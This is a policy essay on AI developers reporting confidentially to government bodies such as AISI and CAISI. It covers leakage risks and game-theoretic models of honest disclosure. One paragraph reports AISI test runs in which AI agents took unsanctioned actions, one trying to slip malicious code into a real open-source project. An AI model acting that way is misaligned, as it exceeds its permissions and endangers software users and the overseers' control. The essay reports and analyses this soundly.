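AISI sometimes publishes results for named models. In December 2024 it published a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which it conducted with its American counterpart. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. For that evaluation AISI used a simulated attack, which it calls "The Last Ones", on a small, weakly defended network.

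In December 2026, AISI reported more striking results from a harder simulation, "Zero Energy", which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The simulation took five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The test network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result doesn't show that the released product could break into any well-protected company. AISI nevertheless described its findings as a lower bound.

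Officials knew about these results before the public did. AISI gave the findings to the Prime Minister before a Monday speech in which he called for a clear limit to keep humans in control of AI, according to TRT Haber. AISI published them the next day, when GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released model had stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests. One limit of early testing is that the model officials examine may differ from the one customers get.

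Other AISI publications describe trends across the industry. In April 2026 the institute estimated that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. It has also found that recent leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap it measured through most of 2025 was wider, at six to ten months.

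Trend figures are easier on developers because they needn't identify any company's results, but they are less useful to a regulator deciding what to do about one company. A faster trend might mean that AI is speeding up research, or that companies have bought more computing power, hired more people or found better training methods. With named results, officials at least know which model to worry about, though they can learn no more about OpenAI's research speedup from Zero Energy than from the doubling time.

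It is unclear how much influence developers have over what AISI publishes. AISI has published unflattering findings about their models. In 122 test runs in July 2026, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents, 17 by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, though AISI found no resulting harm. This suggests that developers don't have a complete veto, but they may still comment on drafts or ask AISI to remove details, and outsiders can't tell how many results AISI has left unpublished.

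Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that CAISI stopped releasing its safety assessments in 2026, that it had no permanent director, and that a White House office had asked CAISI staff to report to that office informally. This account is second-hand, and CAISI still issues guidance, such as the November draft on uplift. If CAISI has stopped releasing its assessments, US officials may be learning a good deal from tests that the public never hears about.

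### What developers risk by cooperating

Neither institute is a regulator, and for now neither can fine a developer for what it finds or order a company to hand over a model. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* describes CAISI's job as making voluntary agreements and evaluating models. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Narayan has since declined to rule out a law on pre-deployment testing.

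This should make developers more willing to share. A company that shows AISI a dangerous capability gets advice on its safeguards from people who can't punish it. But the institutes work for governments that can act on the findings. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over their cyber capabilities, and later asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while it assessed the model. Whatever part CAISI's tests played in those decisions, a developer can see that a high score for dangerous capabilities might delay a product.

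The lack of powers also means an institute can't insist on access. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. American testers did get access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

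Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. It added that it was working with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had the model. He also said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

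Later in September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an official described it as the policy for "every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg and OpenAI declined to comment, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic also declined to comment on Politico's story. The decision on Mythos 5.1 came three weeks before the report. The timing and Anthropic's mention of the US government make it likely, though not certain, that the request explains the decision.

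CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access without angering the White House. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) says the reversal covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed lobbying by Narayan. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan confirmed the reversal the next day but, when Bloomberg asked how long it would last, said that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

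Nobody in this dispute claimed that AISI had leaked anything to a competitor. The stated American aim was to secure US systems before foreign partners received the models. A developer that fully trusts a testing body can still withhold a model from it because the developer's own government objects. AISI regained access in time to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release, but it has no legal right to access the next model.

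## Can information given to a government reach rivals?

A rival can learn what a developer privately told a government in at least five ways. It can request the records under a freedom-of-information law, or get them through a court or a legislature. Hackers can steal them. An official can pass on what they contain, or remember it after moving to another job. A rival can sometimes work out what a government knows from its actions. All of these count as *leakage*, even if nobody breaks a rule.

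The channels AI developers use to report to governments are new, and the documented cases come from older channels used by banks, drug companies and grocers. A leaked AI report might also go unnoticed for a long time, because a rival that had read it would have good reason to keep quiet.

### Records requests

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, so a company's competitors can request information it supplied. Kwoka examined request logs from 2013 in *Inside FOIA, Inc* (2016) and found that commercial requesters made 69 percent of requests to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 79 percent to the Environmental Protection Agency and about three-quarters to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some of them wanted information about competitors. Others were resellers, which request federal records in bulk and charge for access. Kwoka's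 longer article, *FOIA, Inc* (2016), calls this trade a cottage industry.

These percentages probably overstate the danger to trade secrets. The environmental agency estimated that about 80 percent of its requests were for records on a particular property, most often from consultants checking a site before a sale. But an agency that holds valuable information about AI companies should expect their competitors to know how to request it.

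California exempts internal-use summaries from its public-records law, so rivals can't obtain them through a records request. CAISI is a federal body, so FOIA applies to it. A developer that reported its research speedup to CAISI would rely mainly on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, to keep the figure from being released.

In 2019, the Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to withhold business information under Exemption 4. Argus Leader Media, a South Dakota newspaper publisher, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much shoppers redeemed in food-stamp benefits at each store over five years. After hearing expert evidence, a district court found the feared harm to the stores' competitive position speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The department did not appeal, but a grocers' trade group, the Food Marketing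 Institute, did, and it won in the Supreme Court. According to the Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, agencies should no longer ask whether release would cause substantial competitive harm, the test that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had applied since 1974. The table compares that test with the new rule.

| | Before June 2019 | Since June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
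| Information the government required | Confidential mainly if release would substantially harm the company's competitive position, or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future | Confidential at least if the company keeps it private and the government has given some assurance that it will do the same |
| Information the company volunteered | Confidential if the company did not customarily publish it | Same test as for required information |

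Developers work with CAISI voluntarily, so the old rule would also have protected most of what they tell it. The change matters more for compulsory federal reporting, like the duty President Biden created in 2023. A company reporting its speedup under such a scheme would not have to prove that the number could help a rival.

Three justices wanted to keep some requirement of harm. Justice Breyer would have exempted information only if its release would cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests, and embarrassment would not be enough, according to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A speedup figure would probably meet that test, but a report that a developer had failed to monitor its internal models might not, if publishing it mainly made the developer look careless. The majority's rule exempts both, so Exemption 4 now protects a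 company's reputation as well as its trade secrets.

A developer should check whether the government has assured it of privacy. The Supreme Court left open whether information needs such an assurance to be treated as confidential, but the Justice Department tells agencies to look for one. The assurance can be express or implied, but a company normally can't expect confidentiality for a kind of record the agency has released before, unless the agency promises it. Government testers have published results for named models, so a developer that also tells them how its staff use a model would want a written promise covering that information. Outsiders don't know whether the CAISI agreements contain one. Agencies have long notified companies before releasing commercial information, which gives a developer a chance to object.

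Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold a record, while the U.S. *Trade Secrets Act* makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose certain business information without legal authority. The Act covers a company's trade secrets and also its "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". A breakdown of which research tasks AI does would easily fit that wording, even if a court doubted that it was a trade secret. An official who breaks the law faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must also be removed from their job.

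Prosecutors seldom use this law. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from a Syracuse University project that collects federal enforcement data, lists two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026 for disclosures of any kind. This may be because officials rarely leak or because prosecutors rarely find out who did. The law doesn't cover state employees, so it doesn't protect a summary held by Cal OES. It also doesn't cover foreign officials with whom CAISI might share its results.

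Two smaller risks remain even when the law protects a developer's information. The first is that confidentiality can expire. The SEC lets companies keep some exhibits to their public filings confidential, typically for ten years, and its officials told Kwoka that some requesters ask for them as soon as the period ends. This matters little for AI, because a ten-year-old speedup figure would be useless to a rival, and California's exemption has no end date. The second risk is that an agency releases confidential material by mistake. FDA staff had to read every inspection form requested in 2013 to find the few with confidential material, even though they released 93 percent of the forms in full. A reviewer who doesn't know AI research could miss a sensitive line in a technical document.

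### Courts and legislatures

A judge can order a company or an agency to hand over a document even if it is exempt from records requests. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery, and can subpoena them from people outside the case.

In *Department of Justice v. Landano* (1993), the Supreme Court considered whether sources who talked to the FBI could have expected confidentiality when the FBI might have to reveal their statements at a trial. The person requesting the records argued that they could not, but the Court disagreed. As the Justice Department explains, someone can speak in confidence while knowing that a limited number of others may hear, as long as they don't expect indiscriminate publication. The ruling helps protect information from FOIA requests, but it assumes that a confidential statement can still come out in court.

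Under section 1906 of the federal criminal code, a bank examiner commits a crime by revealing the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans without permission. The ban does not apply if a court orders the disclosure, or if Congress or one of its authorised committees directs it.

California's SB 53 has no clause about subpoenas or discovery. Suppose a rival sues the developer in the running example for allegedly stealing research methods, and demands its internal-use summaries. The rival wouldn't need to involve Cal OES, since the developer has its own copies. The rival could have demanded the measurements behind the summaries even without the reporting duty, but the duty makes the rival's work easier because it leads the developer to write a short, readable account of information that might otherwise have stayed scattered across internal messages and dashboards.

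A judge can limit the damage by allowing only the rival's outside lawyers and experts to read such a document. If they obey, the rival's researchers never learn about the speedup. This restriction is harder to maintain once the parties argue about the document in open court.

Legislative inquiries are less predictable, since legislators often want publicity for what they find. In April 2025, after hackers had broken into the email of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises many of America's largest banks, committees in both houses of Congress asked the agency for more information. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that journalists then saw a draft of the OCC's letter to Congress. The details they published from it concerned the agency's review of the stolen emails and exposed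 no bank's secrets. They didn't reveal who had shown them the draft, so the leak may have come from the agency or from Congress. A letter containing a company's research figures could have leaked in the same way.

California legislators who wanted to cap automated AI research would want to see the summaries. SB 53 doesn't settle what would happen if a committee subpoenaed the summaries.

### Hackers

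The attack on the OCC was a serious failure of a private channel. According to the OCC's (2025) letter to bank chief executives, the intruder got in through a service account with administrator privileges and spied on the mailboxes of more than 100 officials. The breach lasted from May 2023 to February 2025, according to Sagalow (2025), writing for S&P Global Market Intelligence. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* puts the number of emails at more than 150,000.

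According to Robertson and colleagues, banks send the OCC not only financial figures but also reports on their cyber defences, assessments of their vulnerabilities, and the contents of National Security Letters, in which the government secretly asks for information for terrorism and espionage investigations. Two months after discovering the attack, the OCC still hadn't told the banks what kinds of data the hackers had taken.

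The banks were also slow to hear about the breach. The agency noticed unusual activity on 11 February 2025 and confirmed the next day that it was unauthorised, according to *OCC Notifies Congress of Incident Involving Email System* (2025). It issued a first public notice on 26 February, but many banks didn't know about the breach until journalists reported it in April. An AI company could also learn of a breach late, because SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to tell a developer when somebody has broken into the developer's reports.

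JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon reacted by pausing electronic sharing with the OCC, and Sagalow, citing other media, says Bank of America did too. David Weber, a former OCC lawyer, called this a "historic" act of defiance. Another former OCC lawyer, Carleton Goss, thought the banks' position was reasonable because they also owe confidentiality to others.

The banks changed how they sent information to the OCC, but there is little sign that the regulator could no longer find out what it wanted to know. Its examiners work on site at the banks and kept their access to the information they needed. Advisers suggested paper and flash drives as substitutes for email. Citigroup, which was under tighter supervision because of an earlier enforcement order, didn't cut back its sharing at all. Its weaker position with the regulator may be the reason, though nobody from the bank confirmed this.

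After a similar attack, AI developers with voluntary agreements could stop giving a testing institute sensitive information. A developer subject to SB 53 would still have to send its summaries, but it could shorten them because the law doesn't prescribe their contents. Cal OES has no examiners inside the companies who could collect what the summaries left out. A breach could therefore reduce what the state learns about AI by more than the OCC's breach reduced what the OCC learned about banks.

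None of the reporting on the OCC hack describes a bank obtaining a competitor's secrets. In April 2025 it was still unclear who had carried out the attack, and security experts worried mainly about extortion and follow-on attacks. It is easier to imagine stolen information reaching a rival when the hacker is a foreign government that wants its own companies to catch up. Robertson and colleagues mention that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had reached unclassified documents at the US Treasury through an outside supplier, a breach the Treasury disclosed in December 2024. China has AI developers that compete with American ones and could use a stolen description of how AI had sped up someone's research.

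How much a thief can learn depends on how much the government has collected. Kwon and Casper, comparing SB 53 with other laws, point out that it requires summaries but not the evaluation data behind them. A thief would learn little from a one-page summary that reports no serious risk. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, would let regulators request code, data and model weights. If an agency stored those, a thief could steal the model itself. But an office that receives a summary from every large developer is a convenient target even if each summary contains little, because one successful attack exposes them all.

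### Officials who trade or change jobs

Leaks by officials are hard to study because the people involved hide them. Reeb, Zhang and Zhao (2014), in *Insider Trading in Supervised Industries*, looked for evidence of them in stock trading. If officials, or people they talk to, trade on what a company tells a regulator in private, unusual trading should appear after the company reports the information and before the public learns it.

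The study compared firms that have a supervising agency, such as banks, insurers, drug companies and utilities, with firms that don't. Mathis (2014), in *Study casts new light on insider trading*, a Southern Illinois University article about the research, describes the three signs the team looked for: abnormal returns in the days before news becomes public, jumps in short selling (bets that a share price will fall), and patterns of buying and selling that suggest some traders know more than others. The test of abnormal returns used 1,930 supervised firms and 4,638 others.

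Supervised firms showed substantially more signs of insider trading before they announced their earnings than other firms did. On its own, this is weak evidence against regulators, because a bank differs from a software company in many ways. The timing is better evidence, because the signs became stronger in the first few days after firms gave private information to their regulators. But a company's own staff know the same figures at that time and could be the ones trading.

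Reeb and colleagues therefore also looked at times when the regulator knew something that the company's insiders didn't. Zhao, one of the three researchers, gives the example of a drug company waiting for the FDA to rule on a new drug. Nobody at the company should know the decision yet, so a burst of trading just before the announcement points to the agency or to someone it has told. The signs of such trading were stronger where regulators were more lenient and in states with more political corruption, which is also consistent with leaks from regulators. The researchers put the resulting transfers at more than $1 billion a year.

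"It's all indirect evidence," Zhao told Mathis. The team didn't know who the traders were or how they got the information, and suggested possibilities from pillow talk to tips for hedge fund managers. The study also looked at traders, not competitors. A trader can profit within days from a single fact, such as whether a drug will be approved, while a rival AI company would need much more detail and months of work to benefit from someone else's research methods.

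Still, the result should worry a developer that assumes officials keep secrets because the rules require it. An official who learned that AI had made a developer's research 3.6 times faster might profit by trading shares in a chip supplier rather than in the developer itself, and such trades would be hard to connect to a confidential report. Need-to-know rules like California's help by reducing the number of people who could do this.

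Officials can also take what they know to a new employer. Few people understand frontier AI policy, and they move between the organisations that make it and those subject to it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists 18 people as writers or advisers. When it came out, one of them worked at Cal OES, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. None of the three had moved from a government office to an AI company, and nothing suggests that any of them disclosed anything improperly. But the list is evidence of a small labour market, in which someone who reads summaries at Cal OES one year might get an offer from a developer the next.

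What officials remember is harder to control than documents. A former official who has read the summaries can follow every confidentiality rule and still steer a new employer away from an approach that failed elsewhere, perhaps without noticing. The Trade Secrets Act does not cover states, and even if it did, it would be hard to apply to such a case because it is written for current officers and employees. SB 53 sets no waiting period before staff who have read the summaries can join a developer, though California's general ethics laws may restrict some moves.

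A strict waiting period would make it harder for Cal OES to hire the people it needs to tell a serious assessment of internal use from an empty one. Most of them could earn more at an AI company, and fewer would take a job at the agency if it barred them from the industry for years afterwards. A milder rule would bar former officials only from work on the subjects they read about, but somebody would have to check what they were working on.

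### What a government's actions give away

A rival can learn something from a government that releases no documents. Investment advisers often ask the SEC for its investigative files on a company that a client wants to buy. If the SEC replies that it found no records, the adviser can infer that the company is probably not under investigation. Barry Walters, who ran the SEC's FOIA office, told Kwoka that advisers learn as much from this reply as from records, and sometimes more.

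The same can happen with AI. When the US government directed Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, every competitor could conclude that officials took the models' cyber capabilities seriously. This may have added little to what competitors knew, since Anthropic's own publications had already described the models as powerful. An attentive rival might also have guessed from the British Prime Minister's December speech that AISI's unpublished results had alarmed him, though AISI published them a day later.

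Action against a single company reveals more than a speech does. If a regulator with the power to do so ordered the developer in the running example to put more people in charge of its research, competitors would know that AI was doing much of the work there. The regulator therefore could not act visibly on a private report without partly disclosing it. It could avoid some of that disclosure by imposing the same requirement on every developer at once.

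Industry-wide statistics can reveal one company's figures to its rivals when the industry is small. From 2028, New York's office could publish an average speedup for the developers that report to it. Suppose four developers report and their average is 2.4, which makes the total 9.6. One developer knows that its own speedup is 2.0, and two others have said publicly that theirs are about 1.5 and 2.5. The first developer can then work out that the fourth's speedup is about 9.6 − 2.0 − 1.5 − 2.5 = 3.6, even though the office has kept its promise not to name anyone.

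Rounding makes this calculation much less precise. If the office reported the average only as "about 2", the true average could be from 1.5 to 2.5, and the total from 6 to 10. After subtracting the other three, the rival would know only that the fourth company's speedup was no more than 4. Legislators would still learn roughly how far automation had gone in the industry, which may be all they need for a first decision about rules.

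California's anonymised annual report on critical safety incidents could also reveal information to rivals, although Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. If the report mentioned two incidents linked to internal use, a developer that had none would know that both happened at other companies, and only a few companies are likely candidates. It would learn that a competitor had trouble with an internal model, which is of some interest, but not how the competitor does its research.

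### What rivals learn without any leak

The harm from leakage depends on what rivals would have found out anyway. Outsiders see fewer signs of a company's internal AI use than of its products, but companies often discuss that use publicly. Kwon and Casper collect several examples. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that AI wrote roughly 90 percent of the company's code, and described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aims to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Rivals can already learn from these statements the direction of both companies' research and roughly how far each company thinks it has come.

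Public statements can also reveal more than the company intended. Suppose the developer in the running example announces that AI now does 80 percent of its research work but keeps its speedup secret. A rival can put the 80 percent into the formula for research speedup. It also needs to know how much faster AI does that share of the work, but it probably has similar models and can measure this on its own projects. If it guesses between five and twenty times faster, it gets an overall speedup of about 2.8 to 4.2, and the secret figure of 3.6 is near the middle of that range. The estimate could be far off if the two companies organise their research differently, for instance if one can run many steps at the same time.

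Leaks also do less harm because secrets are useful only for a limited time. In AISI's cyber tests, leading open-weight models were only months behind closed ones. The open-weight developers may have caught up through their own research, by copying published methods or by learning from the closed models' answers, so the gap doesn't measure how fast secrets spread. But if competitors reach a similar level within months, however they do it, a leaked summary that is already three months old can save them only a little time.

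Staff who change companies probably take more useful knowledge than any report to a government contains. An engineer who has worked on a research team for a year knows which tasks the models do well, which experiments failed, and how the parts of the workflow fit together, while an official reading a summary gets perhaps a page about it. A developer whose engineers regularly leave for competitors would do little to preserve its lead by withholding the speedup figure from Cal OES.

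This argument is stronger for the overall speedup than for the detailed breakdown behind it. The speedup is a single number that rivals can estimate, and knowing it exactly wouldn't tell them how to match it. The breakdown, which shows the tasks AI does and where people still slow the work, is harder for rivals to guess, and they could more easily act on it. It is also the information a regulator most needs to judge whether research is about to accelerate. A developer could report the number in writing and show officials the breakdown at its own offices, much as banks continued to do with the OCC's examiners, so the government would have no copy for a hacker to steal or a competitor to request.

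## When does a private channel produce more honest reports?

Even a private channel that never leaks helps a regulator only if developers report truthfully through it. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually for a firm that has to inform investors or officials while competitors watch. Whether privacy makes reports more honest depends mostly on whether the developer can prove what it reports and on what it wants each audience to believe.

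### Silence as an admission

Suppose four developers have research speedups of 1 (no speedup), 2, 3 and 4, and each can prove its figure to a regulator. A claim backed by evidence the receiver can check is a *certifiable statement*. The regulator imposes a burden on each developer equal to the speedup it believes the developer has, so every developer wants the regulator to believe its speedup is low.

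If nobody reports, the regulator assumes the average, 2.5. The developers at 1 and 2 can do better by proving their figures, so they do. The regulator now knows that any silent developer is at 3 or 4 and assumes 3.5, which gives the developer at 3 a reason to prove its figure too. Only the developer at 4 is then silent, so the regulator can infer its speedup. Economists call this process *unravelling*. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, traces the result to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published in 1981.

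A proprietary cost can stop the process. Suppose rivals also see the proof, and each developer that reports loses 0.6 as a result. The developer at 1 still reports, because it would bear 1.6 by reporting and 2.5 by keeping quiet. The regulator then assumes 3 for the others, so the developer at 2 reports too, bearing 2.6. But the developer at 3 would bear 3.6 by reporting and only 3.5 by keeping quiet, so it keeps quiet, and the regulator can't tell it apart from the developer at 4.

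Wu credits Verrecchia (1983) and Dye (1985) with models in which firms reveal good news and hide bad news. In Dye's model, firms can hide bad news because the receiver doesn't know whether they have any evidence to show.

A private channel removes the 0.6. The developer with a speedup of 3 then reports, and the regulator can identify the one with a speedup of 4 because it stays silent. This is a good argument for private reporting, because the developers that were hiding had the largest speedups, and those are the ones a regulator most needs to know about.

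The argument holds only if staying silent hurts the developer. In California, a developer loses very little by leaving its speedup out of a summary. Cal OES also faces the problem Dye described, because a developer that doesn't report its speedup may never have measured it.

A developer also probably couldn't prove its speedup. Koessler's (2007) lecture slides, *Strategic Information Transmission*, list things that a third party may be able to certify, such as a firm's debt or a car's maintenance history, and things that it usually can't, such as intentions or the quality of a project. The share of computing that goes to internal models resembles a firm's debt because the company has logs of it. The speedup is harder to certify because measuring it requires comparing the actual pace of research with the pace it would have had without AI, which nobody observed.

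Sometimes a developer can't prove a claim without helping a competitor. Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983), in *Innovation and Communication*, modelled a research race in which firms could communicate what they knew only by revealing something directly useful to their rivals, which made the knowledge less valuable. A developer trying to convince a regulator that people still control the important steps of its research has this problem, since the best proof is a breakdown of tasks that a rival would like to see. A private channel should help by letting the developer show the breakdown to the regulator but not to rivals.

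### Unproven claims and two audiences

Much of what developers report, including their summaries under SB 53, comes without proof. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for claims that involve no expense or penalty and that nobody can check. SB 53 penalises some false statements, so the summaries aren't quite cheap talk, but they are close enough for the theory to be useful.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked when such claims are believable if two audiences care about them. In their model, a sender knows which of two states is true. Each audience then chooses between two actions, and its best choice depends on the state. In the running example, the developer is the sender, the regulator and a rival are the audiences, and the states are a large research speedup (state 1) and a small one (state 2).

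Let *v*₁ be what the developer gains in state 1 if the regulator believes the truth instead of the opposite, and *v*₂ the same gain in state 2. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the corresponding gains when the rival believes the truth. A negative value means the developer would prefer that audience to be wrong.

Suppose the regulator believes whatever the developer tells it in private. When the speedup is large, the truth earns the developer *v*₁ and a lie earns it nothing, so it tells the truth only if *v*₁ is not negative. The same reasoning applies to *v*₂ when the speedup is small. If one of the two is negative, the developer has a reason to lie in that state, and a sensible regulator stops relying on what it hears. A public statement reaches both audiences at once, so the developer adds up its gains from each. Honest communication is therefore possible under these conditions:

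- in private with the regulator, if *v*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ ≥ 0
- in private with the rival, if *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *w*₂ ≥ 0
- in public, if *v*₁ + *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ + *w*₂ ≥ 0

The table applies these conditions to two imaginary developers, one that mainly fears its rival and one that mainly fears that the regulator will cap its research.

| Developer's gain from the truth | Fears its rival: large speedup | Fears its rival: small speedup | Fears a cap: large speedup | Fears a cap: small speedup |
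|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the regulator believes it (*v*) | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| When the rival believes it (*w*) | −4 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| When both believe it (*v* + *w*) | −2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The developer that fears its rival would report honestly to the regulator through a private channel. If its speedup is large, the regulator might help it protect its models from theft, and if its speedup is small, it wants to avoid rules meant for faster companies. But if it reported a large speedup publicly, the rival would copy its methods, which would lower the developer's payoff by 4. In public it would therefore always claim that its speedup is small, and nobody would learn anything. Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion*, because the presence of one audience prevents honest communication with the other. They compare it to a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the subject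 will read it.

The developer that fears a cap always wants the regulator to believe that its speedup is small and the rival to believe that it is large, perhaps to discourage the rival from competing for the same customers. Neither audience could therefore trust what the developer said in private. In public, however, an exaggerated figure would alarm the regulator, and an understated one would encourage the rival. Telling the truth earns the developer 1 or 2 more than lying, so it tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. If this developer's statements moved to a private channel, the regulator would lose an honest figure and get one it couldn't trust.

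Investors probably do more than rivals to discipline AI companies in this way, since a company nearly always wants investors to think its research is moving fast. Farrell and Gibbons give the similar example of a firm that always wants high bond ratings and low wage demands. Privately, it would tell the bond raters that business is good and the union that business is bad, but it can't do both in public.

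In an intermediate case, *one-sided discipline*, the sender would be honest with only one audience in private, but that relationship matters enough to keep the sender honest in public too. If that audience is the regulator, the regulator learns as much from a private report as from a public one. If it is investors, moving to a private channel deprives the regulator of what it would have learned from the public statement.

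A sender that would be honest with each audience separately would also be honest in public, because if honesty doesn't leave it worse off with either audience, it can't leave it worse off with both together. This result depends on there being only two states. In a master's thesis at Central European University, McLean (2008) extended the model to three types of sender and found cases where cheap talk works in private but not in public.

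For research speedup, the most important number is *v*₁, which is negative if a developer with a large speedup would rather the regulator didn't know. In that case, secrecy can't make the developer's unproven reports honest. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may understate automation for fear of intervention, which would mean *v*₁ is negative. California's rules may raise *v*₁, since the officials who read the summaries can't impose a cap.

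Even when a developer can make an honest public statement, it may prefer to say nothing. For example, the developer that fears a cap prefers silence whatever the true speedup is, if without any information the regulator acts as if the speedup is small and the rival acts as if it is large. If the speedup is large, the developer gets 2 from silence, because the rival is right and the regulator is wrong, but only 1 from an honest public statement. If the speedup is small, the developer gets 3 from silence and 2 from honesty.

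Farrell and Gibbons expect a sender in this position to refuse to speak in public, though it might still make meaningless statements in private. A developer's enthusiasm for a private channel is therefore poor evidence that it will report honestly through it. Farrell and Gibbons leave open what a listener should infer when a sender chooses to say in private what it could have said in public. That question matters more for the CAISI agreements than for SB 53, which gives developers no choice of channel.

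### How much leakage honesty can survive

Farrell and Gibbons assume that private talk stays private. The following extension is not in their paper, but it needs only one more number.

Suppose a private report leaks to the rival with probability *p*, whatever it contains, and the rival believes it. If the report doesn't leak, the rival behaves the same way whether the developer lied or told the truth, so the rival's response affects the developer's choice only through leaks. With a large speedup, the developer now gains *v*₁ + *p* × *w*₁ from telling the truth, and it will be honest only if this is not negative. For the developer that fears its rival, this means 2 − 4*p* ≥ 0, so *p* can be at most 1/2. With a small speedup, the gain from telling the truth is 3 + *p*, which is always positive.

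The threshold depends on how much harm a leak would do. If the report had lost half its value by the time the rival learned of it, *w*₁ would be −2 and the developer would be honest even if every report leaked. If the report also contained the breakdown of tasks and a leak did the developer 10 units of harm, the developer would be honest only if *p* were at most 0.2. Some channels may therefore be secure enough for the overall speedup but not for the breakdown. The developer acts on its own estimate of *p*, so news of a breach at another agency could make it less honest even if the regulator's security hadn't changed.

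Leaks make honesty more likely for the developer that fears a cap. With a large speedup, the truth earns it −1 + 2*p*, so it is honest only if the probability of a leak, *p*, is at least 1/2. With a small speedup, the truth earns it 3 − *p*, which is always positive, so it is honest at any *p*. A very leaky channel works like a public statement and restores some of the incentive to be honest that privacy removed.

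*Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) studies leaks in a model where the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will tell each receiver. It measures how much the sender loses by choosing a rule that still works when each receiver sees up to a given number of leaked messages. This commitment is a strong assumption for AI reporting, because a developer normally writes its summary after seeing the results.

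Officials may also be able to reduce the damage by asking questions instead of requesting a full report. *Subversive Conversations* (Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2025) shows that two parties with common interests can reach their best decision even if an outsider reads every message. They go back and forth, revealing enough to decide but not enough for the outsider to tell whether the decision went against its interests. But a developer and its regulator only partly share interests, and a rival is looking for useful techniques, not grounds to object to a decision.

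### When the developer can prove its claims

Which channel works depends partly on whether the sender can prove its claims. *Lobbying with two audiences* (Koessler, 2008) compares public and private communication when the sender can make certifiable statements. In that setting, mutual discipline disappears, and there are new cases in which the sender reveals everything in private but not in public.

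Mutual discipline is no longer needed when the developer that fears a cap can prove its claims. If its speedup is small, it gains 3 by proving this to the regulator, so it does. The regulator then takes silence to mean that the speedup is large, and can learn the truth without the rival present. A private channel therefore works for proven claims, even though it would have been worthless for unproven ones.

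Full revelation is sometimes possible only in private. For example, suppose the government gives valuable security help to developers with large speedups. A developer would then always want the regulator to think its speedup is large, with *v*₁ = 2 and *v*₂ = −3. It still wants the rival to think its speedup is small, with *w*₁ = −4 and *w*₂ = 1. In private, a developer with a large speedup proves it to the regulator and gains 2, so the regulator concludes that a silent developer has a small one.

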